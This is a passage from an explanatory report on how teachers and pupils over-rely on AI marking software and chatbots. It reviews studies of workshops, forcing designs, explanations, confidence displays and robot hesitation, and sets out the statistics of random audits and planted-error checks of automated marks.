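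Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the response and revised the prompt if necessary. In the test, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

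| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts could be due to chance. The pattern looks like the selective doubt that the Estonian lesson failed to produce, but the workshop's effect on poor prompts was not significantly different from its effect on good ones. The workshop pupils may have become pickier about prompts in general. If so, it did little harm to their results, because they did not get worse results when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, whereas pupils without the workshop did.

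The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups tested may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues still provide decent evidence that a lesson can change what pupils do with a chatbot two days later. But the pupils judged prompts and a chatbot's answers, not marks, and nobody yet knows whether the lesson would help them spot a wrong mark.

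### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If a teacher marks an essay before she sees the software's mark, it cannot influence hers. If the two marks then differ by two points, she knows to read the essay again. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide.

In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they chose first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the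 advice, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs also raised how often participants found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who worked without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

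Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without one. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by about five points on the rest. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it suggests that people also rejected more good advice. With a grader that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would correct about two more marks in 100 and introduce four or five errors.

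Choosing an answer before seeing the machine's worked no better than waiting or clicking a button. This is a little surprising if anchoring is the main problem, since only choosing first guarantees an opinion that the machine hasn't influenced. But an independent opinion doesn't help much if people abandon it as soon as the machine disagrees. Most participants in the drone simulation and the Swedish robot experiment changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had all answered first. Choosing first may therefore reduce anchoring without doing much about automation bias.

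Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, though those differences could be due to chance. However, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a school that chooses software by asking teachers which version they prefer may well choose the one that misleads them most.

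Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking to check who benefited. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full task from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who don't, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), having people write their own response before seeing the AI's did not protect them from its errors. They found the extra step too much work and relied on the AI more when they no longer had to do it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements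 about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

Forcing adds much more time for essays than for photographs of meals. A teacher who marks every essay before looking at the software's mark has done all the marking herself, so the software can save her time only on the comments. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* suggests using forcing only when the AI is not highly confident. That would save time but leave out the AI's confident mistakes, which are the ones a teacher is most likely to accept.

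### Explanations and confidence figures

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. According to *Who Does What?*, Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. In theory, an explanation should instead help a teacher reject a wrong mark, because she can see that the reasons for it are bad.

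The form of the explanation seems to matter. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, written reasons made tutors accept more of GPT-4's verdicts, both right and wrong. Highlighting the words that the software classified as effective praise had no clear effect on over-reliance. Tutors accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts with highlighting and 75% with written reasons. But highlighting did not improve accuracy either, and it slowed tutors about as much as written reasons did.

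A highlight shows people where to look without giving them a reason to accept the verdict, as a written explanation does. This difference may explain a result that *AI Watchdog* cites from five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A teacher can check a comment such as "the second paragraph gives the wrong date for the treaty" in a few seconds. But she has to read the whole essay to check "the argument lacks depth", so she will probably either re-mark it herself or accept the comment without checking.

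Cited sources may also work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas sources made them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Marking software could do the equivalent by quoting the rubric line it applied and the sentence it judged in the pupil's answer. This would help least with omissions, because the software cannot quote a sentence to show that an essay has no counterargument.

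Displaying the AI's confidence has a similar weakness. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that added a confidence figure to the explanation when the AI's confidence was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Such figures help if low confidence goes with errors, but they make people more credulous if the AI is wrong with high confidence, because a teacher who sees "95% confident" beside a wrong mark has a reason not to read the essay.

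A school can test a confidence figure by taking a random sample of the marks labelled "95% confident" and counting how many are right. If only 80% are, teachers would be better off without the label. Even with a correct accuracy figure for the whole system, a teacher doesn't know which marks to doubt. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still made the most errors.

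### Hesitant, apologetic and less human-like robots

A robot can express uncertainty through its voice and posture as well as its words. Students in the Swedish high-school experiment seemed to resist a hesitant robot more often than a confident one. But the robot hesitated only when it was right, so the experiment cannot show whether hesitation protects students from a robot's mistakes.

A robot's hesitation has to match its errors fairly closely before it improves pupils' answers. Suppose a robot sometimes hesitates when it disagrees with pupils about true-or-false questions, and it is right in 70% of those cases. Of every ten pupils who keep their own answer because the robot hesitated, seven will be wrong. On questions like these, a robot should discourage pupils from accepting its answer only when that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Hesitating at a lower level of doubt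 could still be useful if it made pupils work the problem out again instead of just keeping their answer, but the experiment didn't test that.

A robot could help children more by admitting mistakes than by hesitating, because selective trust depends on knowing when an informant has been wrong. A robot that says "I added those fractions wrongly, and the answer is five sixths" corrects the false lesson and gives the child some evidence about its reliability. But it can do this only for errors that its software detects or a teacher reports, and the undetected ones do the lasting damage. A general admission that it sometimes gets things wrong is only a warning, and most people in the drone simulation deferred to the robot even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

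Wagner and others, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, advise avoiding features that encourage people to treat a robot as a person. There is little evidence that this would reduce over-reliance. In the online drone simulation, people reversed their answers almost as often for a box with a text display as for a humanoid. The meta-analysis of children's trust found tentative signs that children trust a robot's competence less when it looks more human, so a less human-looking robot might be more persuasive.

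Adults' descriptions of a robot can influence whether older children believe it, so a teacher could introduce the robot by saying what it is good at and what it gets wrong. That would at least give pupils something more specific to check than a general warning.

### Audits that do not depend on vigilance

Few of these remedies have been properly tested in schools. Pupils have taken part in trials of lessons and of a robot's expressed certainty, and trained tutors have taken part in a trial of explanations. The evidence on warnings, and on having people judge before they see the machine's answer, comes from other adults. All of these remedies also rely on a person staying alert through hundreds of marks that are mostly right. In an audit, a person checks a small number of scripts carefully, and the school can use the result to decide how far to rely on the marks for the rest.

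Blind double-marking is the simplest kind of check. The school picks scripts at random from those the software has marked, and a teacher marks them without seeing the software's marks. Somebody else then compares the two sets. This keeps the advantage of having the teacher judge first, and using only a sample keeps the extra work manageable. The selection has to be random because a teacher who picks suspicious-looking scripts learns little about the rest.

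*Human or AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which teachers first marked ten pieces of design work independently. For another ten, they chose between three unlabelled scores, one from an AI, one from teaching assistants and one that combined the two. Hiding the labels prevents teachers from favouring or punishing the AI, but they can still anchor on the numbers. The first task is the better model for an audit because teachers saw no scores.

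A sample of 60 is large enough to reveal a fairly common fault. If 5% of the marks are wrong, each randomly chosen script has a 95% chance of being marked correctly, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong mark is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Chance that 60 scripts include one | Scripts needed for a 95% chance |
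|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

These figures apply when the scripts come from a large pool. They give the chance that the sample contains a wrong mark, which the second marker still has to recognise.

Checking 60 marks and finding one wrong gives only a very rough estimate of the error rate: 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 8.9%. Three wrong marks would give an estimate of 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 14%. If none were wrong, a school could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 5%. That might be good enough for homework, but the school would need a larger sample to use the marks for an important decision.

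The sample may also give almost no information about how accurately the software marks particular groups of pupils. Suppose six of the 60 scripts are by pupils who are new to English, and the software gets 20% of such pupils' marks wrong. There is still about a one in four chance that all six marks are right (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A school that worries about these pupils should take a separate random sample of their work.

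An audit can overstate the software's error rate if the teacher who re-marks the scripts is unreliable. Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of scripts and the teacher on 10%, independently. They will disagree on about 14% of scripts, or eight in a sample of 60, and the teacher will be wrong in five or six of those. A school that counted every disagreement as a software error would report nearly three times the true rate. A third marker should therefore settle the disagreements without knowing which mark came from the software. For essays, the school also has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error, since two good markers will often differ by a point. These steps will not catch mistakes that the software and the teacher share, such as marking long essays too generously.

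One person reading 250 words a minute would take about six hours to read sixty 1,500-word essays. Ten teachers sharing the work would need about 36 minutes each, plus time to decide on marks. Most classes have fewer than 60 students, so it makes sense for a department to pool its scripts.

Planting errors in a batch of automated marks tests the teacher who reviews them rather than the software. Someone replaces some of the marks with ones known to be wrong, counts how many the teacher corrects, and restores the right marks before pupils see them. If she misses 10 of 20 planted errors, her over-reliance on them is 50%. The share of right marks she changes in the same batch measures her under-reliance, as long as someone has established the right marks in advance.

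The school can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she corrected half of the planted errors and 12 real ones, the batch probably contained about 24 real errors, 12 of which remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is very uncertain. Her true correction rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which would leave between 4 and 32 real errors. The estimate also holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A mark of 2 on an excellent essay is easy to catch, so the planted marks should resemble the software's actual mistakes and include some that are too generous. Teachers should know that the school does this, or they may reasonably feel tricked.

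No published trial seems to have measured whether planted errors or blind double-marking improve teachers' use of automated marks. The case for them rests on the arithmetic and on the fact that teachers cannot defer to an automated mark they have not seen.

An audit should cover high marks as well as low ones. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that instructors accept the AI's full-credit marks in important exams and mainly review answers that got partial credit or were ambiguous. This uses their time efficiently if full-credit marks are nearly always right, as they may have been in that exam. Another school can't assume that its own software's full-credit marks are as reliable, and it can't count on pupils to report marks that are too high.

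Suppose software gives full credit to 400 answers, 12 of which are wrong. If the school accepts every full-credit mark, the 12 pupils who gave those answers will go on thinking they were right. Checking a random 60 of the 400 would give the school about an 86% chance of including at least one of the 12. It could then look for the cause, such as a rubric that gives credit for a keyword, and have the software mark all 400 again. It should also sample the marks just below the top, since graders that avoid extreme marks will put some of the best work there.
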